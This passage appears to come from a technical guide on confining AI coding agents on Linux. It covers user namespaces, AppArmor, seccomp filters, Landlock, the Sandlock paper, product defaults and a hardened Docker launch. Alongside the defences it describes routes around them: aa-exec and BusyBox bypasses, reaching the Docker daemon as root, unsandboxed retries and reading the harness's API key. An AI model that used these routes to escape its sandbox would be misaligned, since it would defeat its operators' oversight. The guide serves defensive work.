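The ownership rule also explains a failure in OpenAI's Codex. Codex ran `bwrap` with options for new mount, process-ID and network namespaces, but without explicitly requesting a user namespace. `bwrap` normally adds one automatically, but not when the caller is UID 0, so root in a container without CAP_SYS_ADMIN got "Operation not permitted". OpenAI's *fix(linux-sandbox): always unshare bwrap userns (#13624)* describes the fix, which is to always pass `--unshare-user`. `bwrap` then creates the user namespace first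 and gets the capability from it.

### The argument over kernel exposure

User namespaces let a developer confine an agent this way on a shared machine without asking for root. The program that builds the sandbox has no privileges on the host that an attacker could gain by exploiting it. Without user namespaces, an ordinary user needs an administrator or a privileged helper, and a flaw in that helper can give an attacker root on the host.

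The drawback of user namespaces is that they let ordinary users reach kernel code that only root could reach before. The developers of that code could once assume that its callers were trusted. One example is CVE-2022-0185, a flaw made public in January 2022 in the code behind `fsconfig`, one of the newer mount calls. A faulty length check let a process write past the end of a buffer in kernel memory. The code required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but holding that capability in the caller's own user namespace was enough. On a machine that let ordinary users create such namespaces, an attacker with a local account could therefore become root on the host.

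Preventing unprivileged users from creating user namespaces would have blocked that route before the patch arrived. A seccomp filter that refused `mount` would not have blocked it, because an attacker could reach the flaw without calling `mount`. To exploit the OVSwrap flaw of 2026, an attacker also needed only the rights available inside a private namespace.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, cites a 2023 report in which Google found that 44 percent of the exploits it had seen needed unprivileged user namespaces. The exploits came from a programme that pays researchers for working kernel exploits. Researchers can use any route the target leaves open, so the figure doesn't measure how often attackers use user namespaces elsewhere. It does suggest that the kernel code these namespaces expose contains many exploitable flaws.

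The two positions address different risks. A user namespace limits the damage when a container is misconfigured or its runtime has a flaw, but it does little against a kernel flaw, because an attacker who controls the kernel can give a process any UID. An agent sandbox can avoid some of the drawbacks of both positions. The program that builds the sandbox needs to create a user namespace, but a shell that compiles and tests code normally doesn't, so the operator can allow this for the program and block it for the shell.

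### How distributions restrict user namespaces

An administrator can turn user namespaces off on any current kernel by setting `user.max_user_namespaces` to 0. Debian, Ubuntu and some other distributions have also carried a patch that blocks them only for unprivileged users. Both restrictions apply to every program. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes the patch as an emergency measure because it breaks desktop environments, Flatpak and container runtimes.

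Ubuntu therefore introduced a restriction that depends on the program, using AppArmor, a security module that applies a profile of rules to each program. The restriction, controlled by `kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns`, first appeared in version 23.10. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* records the decision to switch it on for 24.04.

A program with a suitable AppArmor profile can use user namespaces as before. Any other unprivileged program can still create one, but AppArmor then moves the program to a profile that denies capabilities and mounts inside the namespace. Ubuntu's developers also tried refusing the namespace outright, but found that many applications handled the later refusal better, according to Launchpad's *Comment 1 for bug 2063976*. The first visible error can therefore appear after the namespace is created, for example `bwrap: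 setting up uid map: Permission denied`.

At first, Ubuntu deliberately gave `bwrap` and `unshare` no profile. Both can start any program in a new user namespace, so a malicious program could have used either one to get a namespace for itself. The developers later wrote a narrower profile that lets `bwrap` build its sandbox but denies the programs inside any privileges in the namespace, according to a participant on the edubuntu-bugs mailing list. This suits agents well. In 24.04, however, the profile moved from the default set to an additional package, `apparmor-profiles`, according to the package log on Launchpad.

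### What the restriction breaks for agents

According to Anthropic's documentation, the default AppArmor policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces that Claude Code's sandbox needs. Anthropic advises users to check whether this restriction is enabled and, if it is, to add an AppArmor profile for `bwrap`.

Codex's sandbox stopped working on some Ubuntu machines when version 0.115.0 began to use its own copy of `bwrap`, although the system's copy still worked there. According to OpenAI's *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/linux-sandbox/README.md*, this happened because the profile applies to `/usr/bin/bwrap` but not to copies elsewhere. The developers changed Codex to prefer the system's copy.

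The restriction also affects other tools that agents use. Developer builds of the Chromium browser lose their normal sandbox. Chromium offers an older set-user-ID helper as one alternative, but it does not work under no_new_privs. In January 2026, a user of the container manager Incus could not run rootless Podman inside a container on an Ubuntu 24.04 server. The advice in the AppArmor mailing list thread *Need assistance with DENIED userns_create for non-root podman inside an Incus container* was to give the container a profile that permits user namespaces or to disable the restriction.

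There are several ways to get an agent's sandbox working again:

- **Install the distribution's `bwrap` and load its profile.** OpenAI recommends this over disabling the restriction for the whole machine, and says that on Ubuntu 25.04 installing the package should be enough. The profile covers only `bwrap` itself, as Anthropic points out, so commands inside the sandbox do not get its permissions.
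- **Write a profile for another program at a fixed path.** The program should be in a directory that only root can write to. If the agent could replace the file, it could run anything with the profile's permissions.
- **Disable the restriction.** A portable application that carries its own `bwrap` and runs from any directory may have no other choice, according to a message on the edubuntu-bugs mailing list. This removes the protection from every program on the machine. It is easiest to justify in a virtual machine that runs only the agent, where a kernel exploit gains less.
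- **Use a weaker sandbox.** Claude Code has a setting called `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` for Docker containers that lack privileged namespaces. Anthropic warns that it considerably weakens the sandbox, so the container around it has to provide most of the isolation.

### How well Ubuntu's restriction holds

Qualys found three ways around the restriction and reported them to Ubuntu. One is to use `aa-exec`, a command that starts a program under a chosen profile. Another is to run commands through BusyBox, a shell that Ubuntu installs by default with a profile that permits user namespaces.

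Ubuntu does not regard these as vulnerabilities, since they give a process no more than most other distributions already allow. It also argues that the restriction still protects applications that AppArmor confines properly, or whose flaws don't let an attacker start a general-purpose shell. But an agent with a shell can already run any installed program, so on a default Ubuntu machine the restriction would probably delay a determined agent only briefly.

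An operator can make the restriction more effective by disabling the BusyBox profile and setting `kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_unconfined` to 1, which blocks the `aa-exec` route. On desktop machines, the file manager Nautilus has a similarly broad profile. Any other installed program with such a profile may offer the same bypass, and `sudo aa-status --filter.mode=unconfined` lists them. LXD, another container manager, switches off the whole restriction if it is running.

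The second setting also causes problems. In the forum thread *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*, users found that `apt` no longer worked in unprivileged containers. One participant wrote that the setting breaks nearly all container managers that rely on user namespaces, and that other distributions leave it at 0. Another objected that the proposed solution was to turn security off. A machine that runs only one agent under `bwrap` avoids most of these problems because it needs no container manager.

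### User namespaces in Kubernetes

Kubernetes 1.36, released in April 2026, made user namespaces generally available for pods, which are groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together. The feature began as an alpha in version 1.25, and according to *User namespaces graduated stable in Kubernetes 1.36*, much of the delay came from waiting for container runtimes and the kernel to support it.

A Kubernetes pod gets its own user namespace only if the operator sets `hostUsers: false` for that pod. Kubernetes then gives the pod 65,536 host UIDs, starting above 65535, and never assigns the same range to two pods on one machine. With the default limit of 110 pods, this takes 110 × 65,536 = 7,208,960 UIDs. Files belonging to the host or to other pods normally have owner UIDs outside the pod's range, which limits what an escaped process can read.

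The feature has some requirements and limits, as Kubernetes documents:

- In practice it needs Linux 6.3, a recent container runtime such as containerd 2.0, and filesystems that support ID-mapped mounts. NFS, a common network filesystem, does not.
- A pod with its own user namespace cannot use the host's process-ID namespace or raw disk devices.
- It normally cannot use the host's network either. Kubernetes' *KEP-5607* proposes to allow this, and version 1.36 includes it as an alpha feature.

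For an agent, the main advantage of a user namespace is that an operator can grant a capability inside it without granting that capability on the host. An agent that tests VPN software can have CAP_NET_ADMIN in a pod with its own user namespace and configure only that pod's network. It would not have had the system-wide CAP_NET_ADMIN that the SMC-D flaw required.

The programs that manage pods still run as root on each machine. Kubernetes 1.37, released in September 2026, promoted to beta a separate feature that lets them run inside a user namespace under an ordinary account. In its post, Kubernetes lists five past flaws in these programs and in container runtimes that let attackers break out. It also says that user namespaces do not protect against flaws in the kernel itself and recommends combining them with seccomp.

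Kubernetes' strictest security standard, Restricted, normally rejects pods that may run as root, but it accepts them if they set `hostUsers: false`, because this gives them a user namespace whose root is unprivileged on the host. An agent's pod can therefore start as root even if the cluster's operator believes the policy forbids it. Files that the pod then creates in a mounted host directory would belong to the host's real root, so setting `runAsUser` to a nonzero UID is still worthwhile.

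## Forbidding system calls and paths with seccomp and Landlock

The shell on the example host has no capabilities, so the kernel already refuses its attempts to mount a disk or load a module. A launcher can also block some of these calls with a seccomp filter, and use Landlock to limit which paths the shell may open. Neither requires root. Once in place, both apply to the process and all its descendants, and no process can remove them.

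### Why refuse the same call twice

A seccomp filter blocks a forbidden system call even if the process gains a capability after it starts, because the filter runs before the kernel checks capabilities. For example, an operator may add CAP_SYS_ADMIN to a container for one test and forget to remove it, or the process may create a user namespace and receive a full set of capabilities there. A filter can also keep a process from reaching faulty kernel code. One that refused `fsconfig` would have blocked the route to CVE-2022-0185, a flaw in the kernel code that handles that call.

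Other dangerous calls need no capability. Without one, a process can create a user namespace or, where Yama allows it, trace another process with the same UID. A filter that refused `pidfd_getfd` should also have stopped the 2026 attacks on the ptrace access check that relied on that call.

### What a filter receives and returns

A seccomp filter is a BPF program of at most 4,096 instructions. At each system call, the kernel passes it the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw 64-bit numbers. The filter cannot follow pointers into the process's memory. The Linux kernel documentation presents this limit as a protection, because another thread could otherwise change the contents after the filter had checked them and before the kernel used them.

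The filter's return value determines whether the kernel runs the call, skips it and gives the program an error number set by the filter, or kills the process. The kernel can also log the call or pass it to another process for a decision. When a process has several filters, the kernel runs them all and uses the strictest result, so an agent process that adds its own filter cannot loosen the launcher's.

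When an agent's process makes a forbidden system call, returning an error is usually better than killing the process. If a compiler is killed, it looks like it crashed, and the agent may spend a long time trying to fix the crash. An operator can find out which calls a project needs by first running its test suite under a filter that only logs.

### A sample filter

This filter, in pseudocode, is for a shell on an x86-64 machine:

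```
if the architecture is not x86-64:           kill the process
if the call number is above 0x3fffffff:      kill the process

if the call is ptrace, process_vm_readv,
   process_vm_writev or pidfd_getfd:         return EPERM

if the call is mount, umount2, pivot_root,
   open_tree, open_tree_attr, move_mount,
   fsopen, fsconfig, fsmount, fspick
   or mount_setattr:                         return EPERM

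if the call is unshare or clone
   and (argument 0 & 0x10000000) is not 0:   return EPERM
if the call is setns:                        return EPERM

if the call is clone3 or io_uring_setup:     return ENOSYS

otherwise:                                   allow
```

EPERM is the error "Operation not permitted", and ENOSYS means that the kernel does not have the call.

The first two lines are necessary because one processor can accept several system call numbering schemes. On x86-64, ptrace is call 101, but a program that uses the older 32-bit convention requests it as call 26. A filter that checked only for 101 would let that request through. The second line covers x32, another convention, which has the same architecture code as x86-64 but sets a high bit in every call number. With these lines in place, 32-bit programs no longer run, which matters only to projects that build them.

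The flag `0x10000000` requests a new user namespace. The filter tests only that bit of the argument, because a caller can combine the flag with others. Refusing `setns` keeps the shell from joining an existing user namespace.

The Linux man page *seccomp(2)* strongly recommends listing the allowed calls instead of the forbidden ones. The sample lists the forbidden ones, so somebody has to update it whenever Linux adds a dangerous call. But writing a list of allowed calls requires knowing which calls the programs need, and nobody knows in advance which programs an agent will run. A reasonable compromise is to allow every call in a kernel version that the operator has reviewed, except the forbidden ones, and return ENOSYS for the rest. Many programs that try a new call can fall back to an older one when they get ENOSYS.

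The filter also breaks gdb and strace. An agent that needs them must run without the ptrace rule and rely on other limits. On kernels before Linux 4.8 that would be risky, because a tracer could change a system call after the filter had approved it. The kernel documentation still gives this warning for all versions, but the man page limits it to the older kernels.

A process can still read another process's memory by opening `/proc/<pid>/mem`, because the filter cannot distinguish this from opening any other file. Another gap is io_uring, an interface that lets a program queue file and network operations in memory it shares with the kernel. Tux Machines' *LWN on Rootkit, Cleanup on Aisle fsconfig(), Task-level io_uring Restrictions, and More* (2026) quotes an LWN report that seccomp has no control over these operations, so programs that rely on seccomp turn io_uring off. The sample does this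 by refusing `io_uring_setup`. This gap matters most for a filter that forbids network calls such as `connect`, which io_uring also offers. Jens Axboe, the io_uring maintainer, is working on restrictions for io_uring itself.

### The difficulty with clone3

Linux can create a process in new namespaces through either `clone` or the newer `clone3`. A seccomp filter can test the flags passed to `clone` because they are a plain argument. `clone3` instead takes a pointer to a structure that contains the flags, and a filter cannot follow pointers. The filter therefore cannot tell whether a `clone3` call requests a new thread or a new user namespace.

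Allowing `clone3` would make the rule on `clone` pointless. Refusing it with EPERM would break ordinary programs, because recent versions of the standard C library try `clone3` first when they create a thread and treat most errors as final. If the filter returns ENOSYS instead, the library falls back to `clone`, whose flags the filter can check. Chromium's *Linux sandbox* change returns ENOSYS for this reason, as does Berrangé's *seccomp* change to QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. Berrangé notes that the method would fail on a future architecture that offered only `clone3`.

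Passing the clone3() call to a supervisor process does not easily solve the problem. In the LWN discussion *clone3() + seccomp = bad* (geofft and alip, 2025), one reader asked why a supervisor could not check the flags. The other replied that the caller could change the structure holding the flags after the check, unless the supervisor carried out the entire call itself.

### Why no_new_privs has to come first

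A process may install a filter only if it has set no_new_privs or holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN in its user namespace. Without this rule, an ordinary user could use a filter to attack a set-user-ID program. The man page describes a filter that skips `setuid` but reports success. A set-user-ID-root program started under that filter would keep running as root after appearing to drop its rights, much like sendmail in the earlier example. With no_new_privs set, the program never gets root's rights.

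Landlock has the same requirement. On the example host, the launcher can set no_new_privs, apply its Landlock rules, install the filter, and then run the shell. The filter should come after the other restrictions so that it does not block the launcher from setting them up.

### How Landlock restricts paths

Landlock is a security module that has been part of Linux since version 5.13. A process first lists the types of action that it wants to control, such as reading files or creating directories. From then on, the kernel refuses those actions except where a rule allows them. Each rule names a file or directory and the actions allowed there, including everything beneath a directory. Rules for the shell might look like this:

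| Path | Allowed |
| --- | --- |
| `/usr`, `/etc` | Read and execute |
| `/proc` | Read |
| `/srv/project`, `/tmp` | Read, write, create, delete and execute |
| `/dev/null` | Read and write |

The Landlock rules stop the shell from opening anything under `/home`, even if it runs under the developer's UID. Unlike bubblewrap, Landlock leaves the files in place and blocks attempts to open them, so it needs no mounts or namespaces.

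A process can apply up to 16 sets of rules. According to the kernel documentation (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026), every set has to permit an access, and a set permits it if at least one of its rules along the path does. A rule therefore cannot make an exception inside a directory that another rule in the same set allows. If the shell may read `/srv/project`, it may also read the password in `/srv/project/.env`. Bubblewrap can cover that file with `/dev/null`, but with Landlock the operator has to move it out of the directory.

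Landlock also leaves some file operations unrestricted, including `stat`, `chmod` and `chown`. A shell under the developer's UID could not read the SSH keys, but it could see their size and date, and it could make them readable by other accounts. Running the shell under a separate UID prevents it from changing the permissions. Landlock also does not restrict files that were already open when the rules took effect, so the launcher has to close any that the shell does not need.

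The kernel reports a version number for Landlock's features, and older versions leave important gaps:

| Landlock version | What rules can first restrict |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Most access to files and directories |
| 4 | TCP ports |
| 6 | Signals and abstract Unix sockets, which have no file |
| 9 | Unix sockets with a file name |
| 10 | UDP ports |
| 12 | Capabilities and namespaces |

Before version 9, Landlock could not prevent a process from connecting to the Docker socket, so only the socket's file permissions protected it. Landlock's network rules apply to port numbers, not hosts, so a shell allowed to connect to port 443 can reach any server on that port unless a firewall or proxy limits it.

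Salaün advises programs to apply whichever rules the running kernel supports and continue without the rest. This makes sense for an ordinary application that protects its user, since partial protection is better than none. An agent launcher should probably stop instead, because the operator may depend on a missing rule.

### What Landlock does to ptrace and mount

Landlock restricts ptrace automatically. Processes under the same sets of rules form a domain, and a process that adds another set starts a new domain inside the old one. A restricted process can trace only processes in its own domain or one nested inside it, because it must have at least the target's rights. The shell therefore cannot trace the harness or the proxy, which are outside its domain, even if they share its UID. It can still debug the programs it starts, so for an agent that needs gdb, Landlock is more suitable than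 a seccomp filter that blocks ptrace.

The same rule also covers the read-mode requests that Yama does not restrict. It protects `/proc/<pid>/fd` and should also keep the shell from reading an API key in the harness's environment variables.

A process under Landlock filesystem rules cannot change mounts with `mount` or `pivot_root`, whatever capabilities it has, including CAP_SYS_ADMIN in a user namespace it creates. Rules that cover only the network do not block mount changes. Filesystem rules do not block `chroot`, but from version 12, rules on capabilities can do so by withholding CAP_SYS_CHROOT. Because bubblewrap needs to change mounts, it cannot build a sandbox inside a process under filesystem rules. An operator who wants both must apply Landlock after bubblewrap has built the sandbox.

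Version 12 can forbid new user namespaces directly. The Linux kernel mailing list's *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, a July 2026 proposal, explains that a rule on capabilities would not be enough, because creating a user namespace requires no capability. Where version 12 is available, the namespace rule also avoids the problem that filters have with `clone3`, because Landlock decides inside the kernel and does not have to read the call's argument structure from the caller's memory.

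The capability rule in version 12 limits which capabilities a process can use, however it got them. It does not change the sets that the kernel reports, so a process may show a full CapEff line and still get EPERM each time it tries to use a capability.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that combines seccomp and Landlock to restrict commands run by AI agents. It needs no root privileges, container image or namespaces. Landlock enforces the rules known before a command starts, such as which paths it may read. A seccomp filter blocks forbidden system calls that Landlock can't restrict. A supervisor inside the program that started the command makes the decisions that depend on what the command does while it runs. If none of these parts can enforce a rule without a race condition, Sandlock refuses the operation.

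Suppose the policy allows connections to only two servers. The `connect` call passes the server's address by pointer, so the filter sends the call to the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, duplicates the command's socket with `pidfd_getfd` and makes the connection itself. The kernel does not reread the address from the command's memory, so changing it there after the check has no effect.

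The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through a task. For example, an `npm install` step needs the network but the tests that follow may not, so the harness's code can have the supervisor withdraw network access when the test program starts. Sandlock has to read the new program's arguments to do this, and it first uses ptrace to freeze every process that could change them. If Yama blocks the freeze, the program does not start, so this feature will probably fail when `ptrace_scope` is set to 2. Wang and Zheng warn that checking for a program name such as `curl` does not confine hostile code, because an attacker can rename the program.

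In the documentation, Salaün is sceptical of sandboxes that use ordinary processes to control kernel resources, because they can suffer from races or misjudge what the kernel will do. To limit these risks, Sandlock sends its supervisor as few decisions as possible, but an error in the supervisor could still let a forbidden command through.

Sandlock starts quickly. Wang and Zheng ran `/bin/echo` 20 times on a six-core workstation and found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Docker took 44 times as long from start to finish, or roughly 260 milliseconds. That difference is noticeable when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute, each in a new container. A harness that runs every command in the same container waits for Docker to start it only once, but Wang and Zheng did not measure that arrangement. Sandlock's supervisor also slows down network messages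 that it has to check. A small request and reply between two local programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a delay that hardly matters for calls to a model over the internet.

There is less evidence on security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of reading, writing, connecting, separation between commands, and limits on memory and processes, and all ten gave the expected result. They did not test ptrace, mounting or creating a new user namespace, and their paper does not list the system calls the filter blocks by default.

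Sandlock also has stated limits. It requires Landlock version 6, which came with Linux 6.12, and will not run with anything older. Its memory limit counts the address space that a process requests. This is enough to contain accidents, but it is weaker than a control group against a deliberate attack. Sandlock depends on the supervisor and the harness being trustworthy, and it is not designed to stop side channels, local attackers who already have privileges, or deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources.

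Kernel vulnerabilities are also out of scope. The security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026, according to Cybernews. Many of these are probably of no use to an attacker, since kernel developers assign vulnerability numbers freely. But an attacker who exploits just one, in code that the filter leaves reachable, can switch off seccomp, Landlock and every other limit in the kernel. For hostile code from several customers on one machine, Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

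## Settings used by coding agents and container platforms

Most developers run an agent under the limits its maker chose or in a container with the platform's defaults, and few write their own seccomp filters or Landlock rules. Some of these sandboxes are off by default, and the makers' documentation often omits the settings that matter for privilege escalation.

### What an agent's shell gets by default

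The table describes a shell command that an agent runs on Linux with the default settings. "Not stated" means that the official documentation does not include the information.

| Environment and date | UID | Capabilities | no_new_privs | ptrace | mount | User namespaces | On by default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's sandbox, October 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Creates one | No |
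| Codex, documentation of May 2026, source code of February and April | Not stated | Not stated | On | Refused while the network is restricted | Not stated | Creates one | Yes |
| Cursor, May 2026 | 0 inside the sandbox | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Creates one | Yes |
| Development container with a Microsoft image, 2026 | Usually 1000, often with passwordless sudo | None in use, 14 in the bounding set | Off | Allowed inside the container | Refused | Shares the host's, cannot create one | No, somebody has to open the project in it |
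| Docker Engine 29, 2026 | 0, unless the image or operator sets another | 14 | Off | Allowed inside the container | Refused | Shares the host's, cannot create one | Yes, in every container |
| Kubernetes pod under Restricted, version 1.36, April 2026 | Nonzero, or 0 with `hostUsers: false` | None, except that the pod may add CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE | On | Not covered by the standard | Refused | Optional | No |

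OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's Linux sandbox as bubblewrap plus seccomp. *codex-linux-sandbox*, the notes that accompany Codex's source code, also lists the no_new_privs flag and new user and process-ID namespaces. Cursor's *Terminal* is the source for the UID of 0 and explains that Cursor maps the user to root inside a new user namespace. The container rows describe long-standing defaults, and development containers vary with their image and settings.

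Some of the missing settings for Claude Code and Codex can be inferred from Bubblewrap's usual behaviour, which is to run the command under the caller's UID with no_new_privs set and no capabilities. Cursor's use of Landlock and seccomp doesn't establish whether it sets no_new_privs. Both normally require it, but a process that is root in its own user namespace can install them without it. Reading the `NoNewPrivs` line from a sandboxed command would show whether it is set.

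By default, all three local sandboxes mainly restrict writing and let a command read almost the whole disk. Anthropic states that this includes credential files, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide. With one shared UID on the example host, a sandboxed command could therefore read the harness's API key file. Claude Code's `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting blocks reads from home directories.

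Without such a limit, the network rules have to keep a stolen key from leaving the machine. Claude Code starts with an empty list of allowed domains, and Codex starts with no network access. Cursor describes network access as blocked by default, but its default network setting allows dozens of domains, including `github.com`. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can let data out.

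### Side effects of the network settings

Codex blocks ptrace with the same seccomp filter that blocks network access. In a copy of the source code from about February 2026, Codex installs this filter only when network access is restricted, so a developer who turns on full network access to make `npm install` work also removes the ptrace rule. The new process-ID namespace still keeps the command from finding the harness, but it doesn't protect the command's own child processes.

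The same filter blocks every `connect` call, including those to Unix sockets. When network access is off, a command in Codex's sandbox should therefore be unable to reach the Docker daemon, even if the developer belongs to the `docker` group.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks Unix sockets only if an optional seccomp filter is installed. Anthropic also says that `docker` commands fail in the sandbox, but a developer in the `docker` group should check that the filter is installed before relying on them to fail.

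In Cursor's sandbox, `id -u` returns 0, so a script that passes this number to Docker starts its container as root. Cursor therefore provides the real UID in `CURSOR_ORIG_UID`, and its documentation includes an example `docker run` command that uses it in sandboxed scripts. If this command works as written, the sandboxed shell can reach the Docker daemon and, through it, act as root on the host.

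### What the Kubernetes Restricted standard requires

Kubernetes defines three security standards for pods: Privileged (which allows everything), Baseline (which blocks known ways to take over the host), and Restricted. A cluster applies a standard only where an administrator has enabled it, usually by adding a label such as `pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted` to a Kubernetes namespace (a group of objects in the cluster, unrelated to Linux namespaces).

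The standard checks pods but does not change them. Kubernetes rejects a pod that leaves out a required setting instead of filling it in. These are the relevant settings for an agent's pod, with three additions that Restricted does not require:

```
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false    # addition
  hostUsers: false                       # addition
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
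    runAsUser: 1003
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
  - name: agent
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true       # addition
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
```

By default, Kubernetes gives every pod a token for the cluster's API, and an agent process in the pod can read it like any other file. The permissions of the pod's service account determine what the agent can do with the token.

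Restricted requires the seccomp line because, without it, Kubernetes runs the container with no seccomp filter unless the administrator has changed the default on each machine. Restricted also forbids mounting host directories directly and sharing the host's network or process IDs. It doesn't limit which servers a pod may contact, which requires a separate network policy.

### Why local and hosted agents use different isolation

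A local agent has to work with the compilers, settings and files already on the developer's machine. Bubblewrap and Landlock can restrict a command without moving it into a separate container image, and add very little delay.

*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains why Cursor's engineers rejected containers and virtual machines on macOS. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. On Linux, where the first objection does not apply, the engineers chose Landlock and seccomp because no existing open-source sandbox supported `.cursorignore`, a file in which users list what the agent may not see. Hiding those files is the slowest part of starting Cursor's Linux sandbox, because the sandbox has to find each one and mount a locked copy over it.

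A hosted service has less need for a developer's installed tools but more need to isolate workloads from each other, because it runs code for many customers. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. For companies that run their own agents, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated machines, such as virtual machines, and separate environments for users who must not share data.

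Stronger isolation adds time, and how much depends on the work. gVisor, a layer that handles most system calls itself so that they do not reach the host's kernel, barely slows pure computation. According to Anthropic, it makes simple system calls about twice as slow, and work that opens and closes many files 10 to 200 times slower in the worst cases. Large builds open many files, so this could slow a coding agent more than most programs. Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. That is fast enough to make a new virtual machine for each task practical on a Linux server, although the startup time does not include starting the project's own tools.

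### What each product does when the kernel refuses a feature

Claude Code continues without a sandbox if a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported. An earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, says that it shows a warning first. An unattended agent has nobody to read the warning, so its operator should use these settings:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
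    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The second setting makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox is unavailable. The third applies when a command fails in the sandbox and Claude asks to run it again outside. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the retry normally runs without a prompt. In other modes, a rule that already allows the command can also approve the retry, so a developer who once allowed `curl` may have allowed it outside the sandbox too. When the third setting is `false`, Claude Code ignores these requests, but commands that the user has listed as exceptions still run outside the sandbox.

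If the system has no bubblewrap, Codex uses its bundled copy. This copy also needs user namespaces, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Codex warns at startup if the kernel prevents it from creating one. Codex uses the older Landlock method only if the user selects it, and OpenAI supports it only for policies that Landlock can express in the same way. To remove the restrictions, the user has to choose a separate mode, which OpenAI's *Permissions* lists as `:danger-full-access`.

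Cursor's sandbox needs Linux 6.2, Landlock version 3 and unprivileged user namespaces, but it can use bubblewrap if Landlock is not active. Cursor says that if the kernel doesn't meet the requirements, the agent asks for approval before it runs commands. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* reports that some agent sandboxes in containers run commands unsandboxed without warning, and refers readers to Cursor's requirements. The two accounts may describe different versions or settings. The variable `CURSOR_SANDBOX_LANDLOCK_STATUS` shows which method is active, and a harmless attempt to write outside the project shows whether it works.

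On a kernel built without seccomp support, Docker starts containers without its default seccomp filter and records a warning in the daemon's log. Such kernels are rare on ordinary distributions but exist on some small devices.

### A complete launch for the example host

The following command runs one shell command for the agent in a new container. The group that shares `/srv/project` has GID 2000 and may use the proxy's Unix socket in `/run/repo-proxy`.

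```
docker run --rm \
  --user 1003:2000 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:exec,nosuid,nodev,size=1g \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/project,dst=/srv/project \
  --mount type=bind,src=/run/repo-proxy,dst=/run/repo-proxy,readonly \
  --network none \
  --pids-limit 512 --memory 4g \
  --env HOME=/tmp --workdir /srv/project \
  agent-image timeout -k 10 600 bash -c "$1"
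```

The harness must not run this command itself, because a model could then misuse the harness's own tools to reach the Docker daemon. The command belongs in a script that only root can change, and a sudo rule lets the harness run that script with the agent's command as its only argument. Because `"$1"` is quoted and comes after the image name, Docker can't parse any of it as an option, such as an extra mount.

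Each option closes a particular path:

- `--user 1003:2000` keeps the process from using root's ownership of files in the image and in mounted directories. If it escapes with its UID unchanged, it still does not own the developer's files.
- `--cap-drop ALL` empties the bounding set, so even a program that becomes UID 0 gains no capabilities by doing so.
- `no-new-privileges` stops `sudo`, `su` and programs with file capabilities from gaining rights when they start.
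- `--read-only` prevents the agent from changing the container's programs and system settings.
- The project mount provides the only path to persistent, writable files. The developer's home directory and the key files have no path in the container at all.
- `--network none` removes direct connections, so requests to other machines have to go through the proxy.

The command sets no `seccomp` option, so Docker applies its default profile, which Anthropic says blocks about 44 system calls. For this container, these include the mount calls and requests for new user namespaces. The command also does not mount the Docker socket, so the agent cannot use the Docker daemon to start a container with more access. Docker creates a new process-ID namespace by default, so the agent cannot trace the harness or the proxy.

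Docker's default filter depends on the container's capabilities. If the operator adds CAP_SYS_ADMIN, Docker also loosens the filter to allow `mount` and `unshare`. To keep blocking these calls, the operator needs a custom filter, like the sample in the previous section.

Anthropic's hardened example is similar, but it mounts the code read-only, which suits an agent that reviews code without editing it. It also uses `noexec` on its temporary directories. This would add little here, since the agent can already run programs from `/srv/project`, and it breaks tools such as `go test` that build a program in `/tmp` and then run it. Anthropic's limit of 100 processes could also be too low for a parallel build, because Linux counts each thread toward the limit.

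Anthropic also runs Claude Code itself in the container, which confines its file tools but puts the harness in the same container as the agent's commands. On the example host, the harness and its API key stay outside the container, so the harness's built-in file tools still need the precautions described earlier. The `timeout` command ends each job after ten minutes. When `timeout` exits, the kernel kills every other process in the container, so the harness doesn't need permission to signal processes running as UID 1003.

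### Checking the launch from inside

The agent's shell can read its own limits from `/proc`:

```
grep -E '^(Uid|CapEff|CapBnd|NoNewPrivs|Seccomp):' /proc/self/status

Uid:        1003  1003  1003  1003
CapEff:     0000000000000000
CapBnd:     0000000000000000
NoNewPrivs: 1
Seccomp:    2
```

The four numbers after `Uid` are the real, effective, saved and filesystem UIDs, and all four should be 1003. If `CapBnd` shows `00000000a80425fb`, the `--cap-drop` option is missing. A `Seccomp` value of 2 means a filter is active, and 0 means there is none, but the value does not show what the filter refuses. The shell's own `/proc/$$/status` is also worth reading, for the reason given earlier.

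Some harmless commands test the limits themselves:

```
touch /usr/bin/probe              # Read-only file system
ls /home/developer                # No such file or directory
ls /var/run/docker.sock           # No such file or directory
unshare --user true               # Operation not permitted
sudo -n true                      # not found, or refused
curl -m 3 https://example.com     # Could not resolve host
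touch probe && rm probe           # should succeed
```

If the first command fails with "Permission denied", file permissions stopped it and the root filesystem is probably still writable. The last command matters because a container in which nothing works would pass all the other tests.

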